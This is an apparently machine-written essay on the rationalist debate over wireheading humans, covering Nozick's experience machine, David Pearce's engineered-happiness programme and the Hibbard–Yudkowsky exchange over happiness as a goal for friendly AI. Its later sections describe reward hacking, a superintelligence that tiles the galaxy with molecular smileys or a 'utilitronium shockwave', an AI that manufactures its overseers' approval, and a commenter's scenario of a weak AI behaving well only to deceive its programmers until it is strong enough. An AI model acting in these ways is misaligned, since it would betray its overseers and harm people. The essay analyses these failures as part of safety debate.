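# The rationalist debate over wireheading humans

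## The question and the terms it was asked in

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain, with an electric current, a drug or some subtler device. Pleasure normally comes from events, such as eating after a long walk or having a child come home. In laboratory experiments, rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever again and again to receive such a current. Some did so until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety. The word comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which, as Boing Boing recounted in *Wireheading* (2020), addicts run a wire into their pleasure centres and starve to death in ecstasy.

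Between about 2007 and 2012, writers on two connected blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, argued over whether a superintelligent AI with benevolent goals should permanently wirehead everyone. Some held that only pleasure ultimately matters, or asked their opponents for a reason to think otherwise. Their opponents answered that people value many things besides their own feelings, and that a world of blissful brains would have lost most of them.

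AI researchers also use "wireheading" for an AI interfering with its own reward signal, which is a different problem. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on a sister site of LessWrong, gives both the narrow sense and a wider one, which covers any method that directly maximizes a good feeling but fails to bring about what we value, including cocaine and gambling. The wider sense is a poor one for this debate because it defines wireheading as failing to bring about what we value, so it settles in advance whether wireheading is good.

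### Two blogs and a machine's goal

The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006 as a blog about errors of judgement, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a large part of it for about the next two years. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2009 his writing moved to LessWrong, a community blog for "refining the art of human rationality", in the words of the motto quoted in the wiki article *LessWrong*. Readers also wrote posts there, and many of them shared Yudkowsky's interest in superintelligence and in using technology to change human nature. The two who matter most for this report are Scott Alexander, who published *Are wireheads happy?* in 2010, and Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote about the neuroscience of pleasure in 2011, in posts now collected in LessWrong's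 reading list *Wanting vs Liking*.

Philosophers had argued about pleasure for more than two thousand years without anyone having to build a machine based on the answer. The project Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, the design of a superintelligent machine whose goals are good for humanity, made it a design question. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used "Friendliness" as the name for the objective the designers are trying to achieve. A designer has to write down some goal, and "make people happy" is an obvious candidate. Some people did propose it. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, prepared a stock reply for people who told him that programming a superintelligence to maximize pleasure would solve the problem.

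A human philosopher who concludes that only pleasure matters still keeps promises, visits friends and has no means of rewiring anybody, so the theory's odd consequences remain theoretical. A powerful machine with the same theory as its goal would have the means and no competing habits. The easiest way to raise total happiness might well be to stimulate brains directly, and the Alignment Forum's editors warn that an AI "naively programmed to increase human happiness" could do this to people without their consent. These writers therefore came to treat an implication that philosophers could discuss as a curiosity as something like a design flaw.

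### Pleasure, preference and what a desire is about

"Pleasure" here has its broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) uses the word for all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment. It notes that people now often use "happiness" in the same way, although the older sense of that word also included good fortune or success in life. The bloggers mostly meant the feeling. When one of them writes that happiness is not everything, a reader with the older sense in mind could take the remark for nonsense.

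The view under attack goes back to Jeremy Bentham. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* quotes him as calling pleasure "the only good" and pain "without exception, the only evil". Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, added up over everyone. It combines a claim about what makes a single life go well with a claim about adding lives together, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second. Preference utilitarianism also adds across people, but it holds that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies their preferences, whatever they feel.

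A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The name misleads because Bentham's "utility" concerned pleasure, while a utility function need not. Yudkowsky's standard example was a machine that prefers whichever future contains more paperclips. Its utility function is the number of paperclips, and the machine might feel nothing at all. Telling an AI to maximize utility is therefore different from telling it to maximize pleasure, though the two sounded alike to many newcomers to the debate.

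A terminal value is something a person values for itself rather than as a means to something else, though a person can value the same thing in both ways. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave the example of taking an ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. He values being free of the headache both for its own sake and because it lets him get on with the post. He argued that reducing all value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the only result that counts. It is not enough to show that happiness results from nearly everything people choose, or even that it is the most important result. His own terminal values included art, science, love, freedom and friendship, and he denied that any of them reduces strictly to the rest.

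The last and hardest term is the external referent of a desire, which is the thing in the world that the desire is about, as opposed to the feeling of having satisfied it. Suppose two parents each have a daughter abroad. One wants the daughter to be well, and the other wants to believe that she is well. On an ordinary day nobody could tell the parents apart, since both call, worry when she doesn't answer, and are relieved when she does. Their utility functions differ only when a parent's belief about the daughter is false.

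| What happens | Value to the parent who wants her to be well | Value to the parent who wants to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| She is well, and the parent believes it | 1 | 1 |
| She is well, but the parent thinks she is ill | 1 | 0 |
| She is ill, but the parent thinks she is well | 0 | 1 |
| She is ill, and the parent knows it | 0 | 0 |

Suppose now that the daughter is ill and no one can help her, and each parent is offered a drug that produces a firm, happy belief that she is well and erases the memory of taking it. The drug gives the parent who wants the belief everything that parent wants. It changes nothing that the table counts for the parent who wants her to be well, because a utility function ranks outcomes, including those in which its owner is fooled. After taking the drug, this parent will feel satisfied and say so, but will be mistaken about the daughter, and can see that in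 advance.

A hedonistic utilitarian recommends the drug to both parents, because both will feel better and the daughter will feel no worse. A preference utilitarian can recommend it wholeheartedly only to the parent who wants to believe. It does nothing to satisfy the other parent's main preference and probably frustrates another, the wish not to be deceived. If that parent also wants relief from distress, that preference counts too, so the preference view does not automatically forbid the drug.

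Most real parents want both the fact and the feeling, and Yudkowsky thought the same of most things worth having. In his account, a discovery has its full value only when somebody really makes it and also enjoys it. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes one future that has the feeling without the fact and another that has the fact without the feeling. In the first, a mind feels that it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. In the second, a machine without consciousness makes genuine discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them. He thought the first future dull and the second close to worthless, so even though he disagreed with hedonism, he still thought that people's feelings matter.

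### Nozick's experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick had put the case against hedonism in its best-known form more than thirty years before. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neuropsychologists who can stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that the person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out for a few minutes or hours, and choose the next two years. While inside, they do not know they are in a tank. Nozick also ruled out some easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them, and the moment of distress before plugging in is trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss.

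Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. People who want to write a novel want to write it, and the tank gives them only the feeling of writing. They also care about their own character, but there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is brave or kind. And the machine confines us to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagined adding a "transformation machine" that would first give us whatever character we wanted, and a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever results we would have produced. He still thought something was missing, because the machines would be living our lives for us. He concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

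In 1989 he returned to the example and asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tied for best, as it must be if felt experience is all that counts. This was a sharper question than whether it beats a terrible alternative such as a life of torture. He added a case that needs no technology. Few of us, he wrote, would wish for our children a life of great satisfactions that rested on deceptions they never detected, with friends who only pretend to admire their work and a mate who is secretly unfaithful. This is the same parent as in the table, who here wants even the daughter's happiness to be about something true.

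In *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the literature, Ben Bramble (2016) reduces the argument to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. Philosophers have commonly taken this to be decisive. "Then along comes Nozick," the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp told the New Statesman (2025), "and apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish." Crisp, however, is among those who have tried to explain away the intuition against plugging in. He has argued that a taste for honesty and genuine achievement would have protected early humans from deception and won them status, so we would probably have it whether or not authenticity is good in itself. Bramble takes this suggestion seriously but asks which of our intuitions about a good life would survive the same treatment. The question is fair, because the love of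 pleasure also has a useful evolutionary history and would be discredited too if such a history discredited the love of truth.

Other hedonists don't challenge the intuition against the tank, but deny that hedonism conflicts with it. Fred Feldman has proposed that a pleasure adds more to a life when its object is real, so the tank's pleasures might count for less. This view keeps the name of hedonism, but it again makes a life's value depend partly on something outside experience.

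Nozick's machine offers at least the appearance of love, work and adventure, while the wire offers only pleasure, so anyone who refuses the machine for lack of real friends should be even less tempted by the wire. But a wirehead can know exactly where the pleasure comes from, so Nozick's point about undetected deception doesn't apply, though his points about doing and being still do.

### What the debate often ran together

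Brain experiments bear on whether a wirehead would be happy. The rats worked hard for the current, but working for something and enjoying it may be different processes. The Alignment Forum's editors mention evidence that most imagined forms of wireheading would drive a person to continue without making them feel happy. They add that nothing seems to rule out a form that would make people happy. Most of the moral argument assumes such a form.

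*Would people choose it?* The evidence here is what people say and do when offered the machine, and several philosophers have since surveyed people about versions of it. Feldman reads the 1974 passage as making only a psychological claim about what matters to us. Richard Kraut (2024), summarizing Nozick, writes that we "would not (and should not)" live in the machine, but "should not" is a separate claim that needs its own support.

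Whether wireheading would be good for someone is a separate question from whether they would choose it. People might refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine because they fear it will break down, are disgusted by wires in the skull, or are attached to the life they already have. None of these reasons shows that life inside would be worse. Bramble therefore asks directly whether it would be best for someone to be plugged in, supposing that nothing goes wrong, and he reports that most people still say no. Nozick held that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it. A preference utilitarian cannot accept this, and must count the wire as good for anyone who, fully informed, wants it and nothing else.

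*May anyone wirehead people without their consent?* Someone who would never accept a wire may still defend other people's right to have one. It is also possible to think a wire would be the best thing that could happen to you and still think it wrong to insert it while you sleep. A strict hedonistic utilitarian has trouble justifying that objection, because in that theory consent matters only through its effects on pleasure and suffering. Yudkowsky objected to more than force. He cared whether people arrived at their condition by their own efforts, even if they would never learn that something had steered them.

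*Should an AI fill the universe with it?* This question is more about the use of matter and resources than about anyone now alive. If only total pleasure counts, the best use of a galaxy is whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per unit, which the bloggers called orgasmium, and human beings are unlikely to be that arrangement. A person could welcome wireheading for every willing adult and still oppose this, or could favour a different kind of engineered happiness, as the philosopher David Pearce did when he proposed raising the whole range of human moods instead of fixing everyone at a single peak. A total hedonistic utilitarian who rejects orgasmium has to do so on factual grounds, for example by doubting that such matter would feel anything.

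## From 1995: David Pearce's case for engineered happiness

The British philosopher David Pearce had argued for engineered happiness for more than ten years before the bloggers began to argue against it. His self-published online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995), proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures and replace it with lifelong well-being that children would inherit. He calls this the abolitionist project. He also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, which promotes human enhancement through technology. In April 2009, as the argument on LessWrong was getting under way, Pearce introduced the manifesto to readers of the blog Sentient Developments in *The Abolitionist Project* (Pearce, 2009) and invited critical questions.

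Wireheading is a small part of the manifesto. Pearce thinks it would be a legitimate choice, by utilitarian standards, for people who want it. But he complains that readers mistake it for the whole programme and dismiss the rest, because it is the easiest option to picture.

### From natural selection to abolition

Pearce's argument starts with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, and pain helps because an animal that hurts when injured learns to avoid injury. Anxiety and discontent help by keeping an animal watchful and striving. Sadness and anxiety are often good for our genes, Pearce writes, and "just psychologically bad for us". This removes one reason for putting up with suffering, the idea that nature arranged it for our benefit. It doesn't yet show that we should get rid of suffering, since love and curiosity also evolved.

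Pearce thinks that improving people's circumstances can't make them lastingly happier. He holds that each person has a hedonic set-point, an average mood to which feedback mechanisms in the brain tend to return them after good or bad events, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. His examples are lottery winners and newly-weds, whose elation wears off. In *The End of Suffering* (2006), an article about Pearce in Philosophy Now, Power adds the example of John Stuart Mill, who in his early twenties concluded that he would not be happy even if all his reforms succeeded. Pearce expects that once people can live in any virtual world they like and find that they still get bored and anxious there, they will stop rearranging the world and try to raise their set-points instead.

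Pearce then argues that people could reset their emotional set-point. He says that in the 1950s, tuberculosis patients who took the drug iproniazid became unusually cheerful after a few weeks and did not need increasing doses to stay that way. He expects better drugs of this kind to serve until gene therapy can raise the set-point permanently. He acknowledges that this forecast is loose. He calls some of his own neuroscience "simplistic to the point of parody" and grants that lifelong bliss with the intellect intact is harder to show feasible than bliss alone.

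Pearce's practical argument for engineering happiness is that people already spend much of their lives trying to be happy, by roundabout means that mostly fail, so it would be rational to take the direct route. He supports this partly by introspection, reporting that he has never caught himself choosing one option when the thought of the other was more satisfying. But this observation is about the thought of an outcome, while his conclusion is about what people get from the outcome itself. Someone may die for family or country, he suggests, because the image of doing so is more satisfying than the image of living on. Such a person isn't pursuing future pleasure, since there won't be any, and an electrode wouldn't give them what they want. The same is true of a parent who wants a daughter abroad to be well and would refuse a drug that only made them believe she was.

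Pearce's moral answer is negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters morally, so no amount of joy in some lives can justify agony in others. He doesn't ask every reader to accept it, because ordinary utilitarians will support the same programme for the sake of the extra bliss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Power that the programme needs only a weaker premise, that by anybody's standards a huge amount of suffering is unnecessary and undeserved. He is right that this is common ground, and it would justify a great deal of work on, say, severe depression. But abolishing *all* suffering requires the further premise that no suffering is worth keeping, which people who value grief deny.

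Pearce's programme covers animals because, in his account, the chemistry of pain is much the same across the vertebrates and doesn't depend on language. He wants to end factory farming and, more unusually, predation. He forecast that the last unpleasant experience on earth would have an exact date, before the end of the fourth millennium, and would perhaps be a minor pain in some marine invertebrate. In an anniversary interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he revisits this prediction and says he now thinks that gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, might let people help small sea creatures before they help themselves. He still expects suffering to last at least several more centuries, partly because the genes behind it will persist unless parents everywhere agree to edit them out of their children. Factory farming is also still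 spreading, and he calls the suffering of wild animals an immense problem.

### Electrodes, uniform bliss and gradients

In his 1999 essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce argues against two pictures of a painless future that he thinks put people off. In one, everybody takes soma, the drug that keeps a shallow and loveless society content in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. In the other, everybody resembles the laboratory rat that presses its lever until it dies. Pearce instead proposes genes that raise the mood set-point, so that moods still rise and fall with events but never become unpleasant. He calls these moods gradients of bliss. He thinks drugs and electrodes could at most be "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" on the way there.

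Pearce also distinguishes gradients from uniform maximum bliss, though in the manifesto rather than the essay. Uniform bliss would be a permanent rapture that is not about anything in particular. He mentions it as a possibility but declines to argue for it, and elsewhere he describes a uniform level of lifetime happiness as "action-paralysing". The goal in the current summary from BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the version of the manifesto now online, is a world in which no experience falls below "hedonic zero", the point where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

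A made-up scale shows how much the difference matters. Suppose moods today run from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, and engineers raise every mood by 30 points, so the new range is +20 to +40. The table compares this with uniform bliss and with a cruder change that raises every mood below +1 to +1 and leaves the rest alone.

| Event | Mood today | Uniform maximum | Whole scale raised by 30 | Only the floor raised |
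|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend dies | −9 | 40 | 21 | 1 |
| You burn your hand on a stove | −6 | 40 | 24 | 1 |
| You miss a train | −2 | 40 | 28 | 1 |
| An ordinary afternoon | 0 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| Dinner with friends | 4 | 40 | 34 | 4 |
| Your child is born | 9 | 40 | 39 | 9 |

Raising the whole scale preserves the order of events and the distances between them. The worst day in the new range is twice as good as the best day in the old one, but losing a friend is still the worst thing on the list. Uniform bliss removes every difference, and so would an electrode while the current ran, if it produced pleasure. Raising only the floor removes the differences among bad and neutral events, so a burnt hand feels no worse than an ordinary afternoon. Pearce's argument requires raising the whole scale, as in the fourth column, but he doesn't always describe it that way. In the 2026 revision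 of the essay he repeatedly writes of raising "the floor of ordinary experience", which, read literally, describes the last column.

### Would motivation and judgement survive?

Pearce argues that sensitivity to change guides behaviour, and that our absolute position between pain and pleasure doesn't matter. On the made-up scale he is nearly right. If a person always chooses the option with the best average mood, only the differences between options affect the choice, and adding 30 to every option doesn't change those differences. This holds for gambles too. An even chance of +4 or −2 averages +1, which is better than a certain 0. After the change it averages 31, which is better than a certain 30.

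Death is the exception. Suppose a year not lived counts as zero, and a patient with a chronic illness faces either ten years at −4 or an operation that carries a 20 per cent chance of death and otherwise gives ten years at +2. Today the expected totals are −40 without the operation and 0.8 × 20 = 16 with it, so the patient should have it. With 30 added to every year, they are 260 without it and 0.8 × 320 = 256 with it, so the patient should refuse. Someone living at the higher level has more to lose by dying, so one would expect Pearce's descendants to be cautious about mortal danger even though every event keeps its rank.

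A real brain may not work like the arithmetic. A drop from 30 to 24 might not seize attention as a drop from 0 to −6 does, because crossing into pain may be what makes people snatch their hands away. Bostrom raised the stove example with Power, and said that anyone who removed the pain would need some other system to make the hand withdraw just as quickly. Pearce suggests connecting the nerves that detect injury to cells that are merely less pleasurable than their neighbours, and he notes that simple robots already learn to avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything. The robots show that avoiding damage doesn't require pain, but not that a human nervous system would do it well on pleasure alone, and Power leaves that open.

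Judgement is harder to protect than motivation because it depends on beliefs as well as values. A person whose values stay in the same order will still choose badly if high spirits lead them to overestimate the odds of success. Mania is the obvious warning, since its euphoria often comes with grandiose ideas, reckless spending and delusions. Pearce describes this frankly and adds that a manic person finds it hard to believe anyone could think something is wrong. He hopes future people will combine the energy of a manic high with serenity and emotional stability. As evidence, he points to people psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are consistently cheerful without being manic. In the 2025 interview he names Jo Cameron as an extreme case, and he wants researchers to study people like her for unforeseen pitfalls.

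Hyperthymic people are good evidence that cheerfulness and competence can go together at the top of today's range, but weak evidence about +30, a level nobody has ever experienced. In *Objections*, the chapter in which Pearce answers criticisms, he considers the worry that humanity might get stuck in a state that is better than ours but still far from the best available. He says no one should lightly dismiss this, but answers that even a badly sub-optimal state would be far better than the present one. That may be true, but it doesn't address how humanity would get unstuck, and contented people would have less reason to look for what had gone wrong.

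Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist who edited the journal *Medical Hypotheses*, raised a different objection when Power interviewed him. He thought a society's power matters more than its happiness in deciding whether it lasts, so a society of perfectly happy citizens would lose to one whose members put off happiness for wealth or status. Pearce replied that well-being goes with assertiveness, and that extremely happy people are hard to dominate. Charlton accepted that happy people are often driven, but still thought that a society which kept its citizens a little short of happiness, and very willing to make sacrifices, would win. His argument requires dissatisfaction to supply a drive that steps between good and better moods can't, which is the stove question on a larger scale. Neither had evidence that would settle it.

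### Is a raised mood a hacked reward?

AI research has given the old objection a new form. Engineers often train a system with a numerical reward that stands in for what they want, and the system may find ways to raise the number without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. A program meant to learn a video game, for instance, may exploit a bug that runs up the score. Critics say that raising a person's set-point is reward hacking in a human, because it increases the signal, pleasure, without increasing the flourishing that pleasure is supposed to indicate. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, a revision of the 1999 essay, calls this comparison "seductive and wrong".

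His main reply is that an AI's reward stands in for its designers' goal, but an organism has no designers, so nobody chose pleasure as a measure of its flourishing. He argues that pleasure is the organism's own evaluation of how it is doing, so raising the set-point is "a direct modification of the evaluative process itself" and does not cheat anyone.

People owe nothing to natural selection, so it is no objection to bliss that it doesn't track genetic fitness. But a feeling can misrepresent its object even if nobody designed it to track that object. A woman may feel that her marriage is going well when it isn't, and if she cares about the marriage, she has reason to object to anything that fixes the feeling in place. Pearce's reply that the change acts on the evaluative process doesn't remove this worry, because his own list of reward hacks includes an agent that tampers with its reward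 mechanism, and that agent is modifying its evaluative process too. His reply works only if nothing matters to people except their own evaluation, which his critics deny.

Pearce's better reply, made almost in passing, is that the proposal leaves achievement, friendship and knowledge intact and changes the background mood in which people pursue them. A thermometer that always reads thirty degrees too high still shows when the room gets colder, but one stuck at its maximum does not. Reward hacking is like the stuck thermometer because it breaks the link between the signal and the world.

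Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards, has an exact version of this point. Suppose an agent acts forever and multiplies the value of each later reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. Adding a constant *c* to every reward then adds *c*/(1 − γ) to the value of every course of action, so the best one stays the best. If the agent can end the run, the constant matters, as it did for the patient. So whether Pearce's proposal amounts to reward hacking depends on which column of the table the engineers produce. A uniform shift is not reward hacking, but a uniform maximum is, and a raised floor is reward hacking for everything below its cut-off.

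Neuroscientists distinguish wanting a reward from liking it, and Pearce concedes that a genetic change that raised liking but removed wanting would leave a creature passively content, with no motive to do anything. He counts this as wireheading in the bad sense. He proposes preserving or even strengthening the wanting system, but gives no genetic method for doing so. He cites a good deal of recent brain research to argue that wanting and liking can be separated. None of it involves a person whose whole range of mood has moved upwards, so such a shift remains a hypothesis even if every study is sound.

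### Boredom, meaning, grief and consent

Pearce has changed his mind about the evidence he used to answer one objection, that permanent happiness would be boring. The manifesto's chapter of replies, most of which he added after 1995, and the 1999 essay both argue that electrical stimulation of the pleasure centres never grows stale, and both describe the self-stimulating rat as enraptured. By 2026 Pearce thinks the rat is "urgently miserable", driven by a wanting that its liking can't satisfy. If so, its persistence is no longer evidence that pleasure never grows stale, since a miserable animal can also keep pressing a lever. His reply to the objection then rests on his other claim, that boredom is itself a brain state that engineers could remove. That claim may be right, but it is much more speculative than the evidence from the rat seemed to be.

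Pearce concedes that most of us are "intellectually quite snobbish" about pleasure and want to be happy for good reasons. He expects people to keep attaching their feelings to particular things. Gradients of happiness would allow this, because a musician with a raised set-point could still love the music and care whether the performance went well. He rejects the complaint that such happiness would be false, arguing that if every mental state is physical, it makes little sense to call some patterns of brain chemistry false and others true.

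This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that feelings caused by drugs or genes aren't real. It doesn't answer someone who minds having false beliefs, such as the parent in Nozick's example, who doesn't want a child to be happy among friends who are only pretending. Pearce locates value in experience, and says that no state of the world outside the brain is necessary or sufficient for it. His reasons for keeping people in touch with the world are therefore practical, such as survival and variety. He allows that in a future where robots did all the work, the loss of survival skills in people bent on pure pleasure "wouldn't in the long run pose a particular problem". Someone who rejects his theory of value can still accept gradients of bliss, and may have a stronger reason than Pearce to prefer them to wireheading.

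Grief is the hardest case for engineered happiness. Pearce imagines a critic who says that bliss is an inappropriate, even disgusting, response to Auschwitz or a private bereavement. He answers that harmless happiness needs no more justification than seeing the color red does. He would keep painful memories available, as warnings and out of respect for those who suffered. But he thinks mourning the past for its own sake would never end, because the mourning would itself be another sorrow to mourn.

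In the table, a mourner at 21 registers the loss as the worst event of the year, thinks about the friend, and might well go to the funeral and help the family. If grief matters because it acknowledges what is gone, most of it survives. But the mourner also feels far better than anyone alive today has ever felt, and a critic who thinks a friend's death *ought* to hurt will say that the important part is missing. Pearce's comparison with seeing red doesn't answer this objection, because grief, unlike redness, is a response to a particular person's death.

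In the 2025 interview, Pearce says that raising your set-point doesn't oblige you to change your values, relationships or preferences, which would answer all these worries. He then calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience" and predicts that life will change beyond our imagination. When Joy asks whether human-like minds have any place in the future, Pearce says no, and that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired". He regards the modest proposal of raising set-points as the first stage of something much larger.

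Pearce insists that nobody will force happiness on adults who refuse it, and asks what right they would have to impose suffering on others. But children and animals can't be asked, and an aim that covers all sentient life leaves little room for families who opt out for good. The manifesto even suggests that future societies may outlaw the deliberate re-creation of today's ordinary states of mind as cruel. Many families might want to opt out. In a poll for the BBC that Power reports, 72 per cent of people said they wouldn't take a legal drug that made them happy, even with no side effects. The question was about a drug, so the result is weak evidence of attitudes to inherited mood, but it suggests that people don't see themselves as being only after happiness, as Pearce's practical argument claims they are.

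### The utilitronium shockwave

Utilitronium is another name for orgasmium, the pleasure-maximizing matter that the bloggers imagined filling the universe. In the interview, Pearce says classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to wipe out even a blissful civilisation with a "utilitronium shockwave", a spreading conversion of matter into utilitronium.

Classical (hedonistic) utilitarianism does seem to require replacing people with utilitronium. Suppose ten billion people live at a steady +30, a total of 300 billion, and the same matter and energy could instead sustain utilitronium with a total of 300 trillion. Under the theory, the deaths are a loss of 300 billion, a thousandth of the gain. Making the people happier doesn't protect them, because utilitronium is by definition whatever yields the most pleasure from the resources. A classical utilitarian with the means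 to create utilitronium could therefore accept gradients of bliss only as a temporary arrangement.

Pearce says that his negative utilitarianism has no such consequence. Nobody suffers in the blissful civilisation and nothing suffers in the utilitronium, so the two are equally good and there is no duty to turn one into the other. This follows from his 1995 theory, which gave pleasure no moral value of its own. It follows less easily from the version he accepts in the interview, where he calls himself a "lexical" negative utilitarian and explains that happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. These two outcomes are tied on suffering, so the tie-breaker favours 300 trillion over 300 billion. To keep his conclusion, he could show that the conversion would cause at least some pain or fear, though a superintelligence that worked quickly and without warning might cause no fear.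 Otherwise he would have to say that a tie-breaker makes an outcome better without creating a duty to bring it about.

Negative utilitarianism also has a well-known problem. If only suffering counts, painlessly ending all life would improve the world. The manifesto acknowledges that the theory would demand this if there were no other way to end suffering. Pearce proposes a genetic way, but he estimates that it will take several more centuries. Suffering would continue in the meantime, so the theory would still favour ending all life if someone had the means. Pearce disclaims any plan to do so, and tells Joy that the world "has no OFF switch". He also remarks that, if Yudkowsky is right and AI is about to extinguish all life on earth, machine superintelligence will turn out to agree with traditional negative utilitarianism. Sadly, he adds, he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong. Pearce thus refrains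 from acting on the theory largely because no one has the means, and a superintelligence that had them would not be restrained by that reason.

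## 2001 to 2008: Why happiness was rejected as the goal of a friendly AI

Pearce wanted to alter brains to make people happier, whereas Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wanted to build machines that would care whether people were happy. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as a way to control them. He wrote that laws are ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

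Hibbard preferred to give the machine an emotion, which he called unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever a machine had just done and unhappiness would discourage it.

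He recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since removing them would raise the average. He therefore modeled the machine on a mother, who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the one who needs it.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in a 2006 draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing. He asked whether a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley-face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine that took its reward from that network might cover the galaxy with molecular smileys, which are far easier to make than happy people.

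Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the molecular smiley scenario requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in a mailing-list thread called *Two draft papers* that programmers do not give an AI its code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is young and weak, he argued, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it about them. By the time it can, the programmers' frowns count for very little against an enormous number of smileys.

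Yudkowsky gave the full argument in *Magical Categories* (2008), starting with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classified all of another hundred. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky never found a first-hand report and warned that this may not have happened, so the story illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

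The mathematics behind the story doesn't depend on whether it is true. There are 2³ = 8 possible pictures made of three pixels, each black or white. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into yes or no, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, 2³ = 8 concepts still fit all the labels, and they differ on the other three pictures. Yudkowsky's example is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which allows 2^65,536 pictures and 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Any feasible amount of labelling would leave almost all of those pictures unlabelled. What the machine does with a new case depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another.

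Hibbard was surely right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a face. But noticing the difference is easier than deciding whether it matters, and it matters to Hibbard because he already knows what he wants the machine to do. His 2001 design makes the problem worse because it permanently fixes what a simple machine has learned as the reward for a cleverer one. The cleverer machine could understand human smiles perfectly and still get its reward from the simple machine's network.

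Hibbard had already replaced the frozen network for recognizing happiness in a 2004 paper, which he quoted to Yudkowsky in the 2006 thread. In that design, one set of learning processes keeps updating how the machine recognizes humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognizes. A second set learns how to act and is rewarded for happiness as the first set recognizes it. The machine therefore depends on human approval, which it may be able to influence or manufacture. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that it would mass-produce whatever it counted as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

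An early commenter on *Magical Categories* suggested that a weak machine would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to make smiles without their approval. The few smiles it could get by pleasing them would be trivial compared with the number it could make later.

### If the machine gets happiness right

The smileys show how a machine might learn the wrong concept of happiness. Yudkowsky added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a *smile* would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start making copies. This is the same kind of failure, since a smile is only a sign of happiness. But even if a machine recognized happiness itself without error, happiness may be the wrong thing to maximize. Better learning methods could in principle correct the machine's concept of happiness, but they would not solve this second problem.

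Robin Lee Powell, another participant in the 2006 thread, raised the second objection, writing that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he had dealt with this in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), where he called for machines that value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. Powell answered that permanently stimulated pleasure centres *are* long-term life satisfaction, or that the machine could find the "satisfaction centers" and switch those on.

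Hibbard then explained what he meant by satisfaction. We recognize it, he wrote, in people who are physically and socially active and who have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation in their lives, and the machine would recognize it in the same way. This does answer Powell, but it makes happiness stand for a whole list of good things. A person with an electrode fails Hibbard's test, however they feel, because their life lacks love and work. Powell had remarked that he himself cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would pursue only what makes them happy. That remark was therefore closer to Hibbard's own view than either of them noticed.

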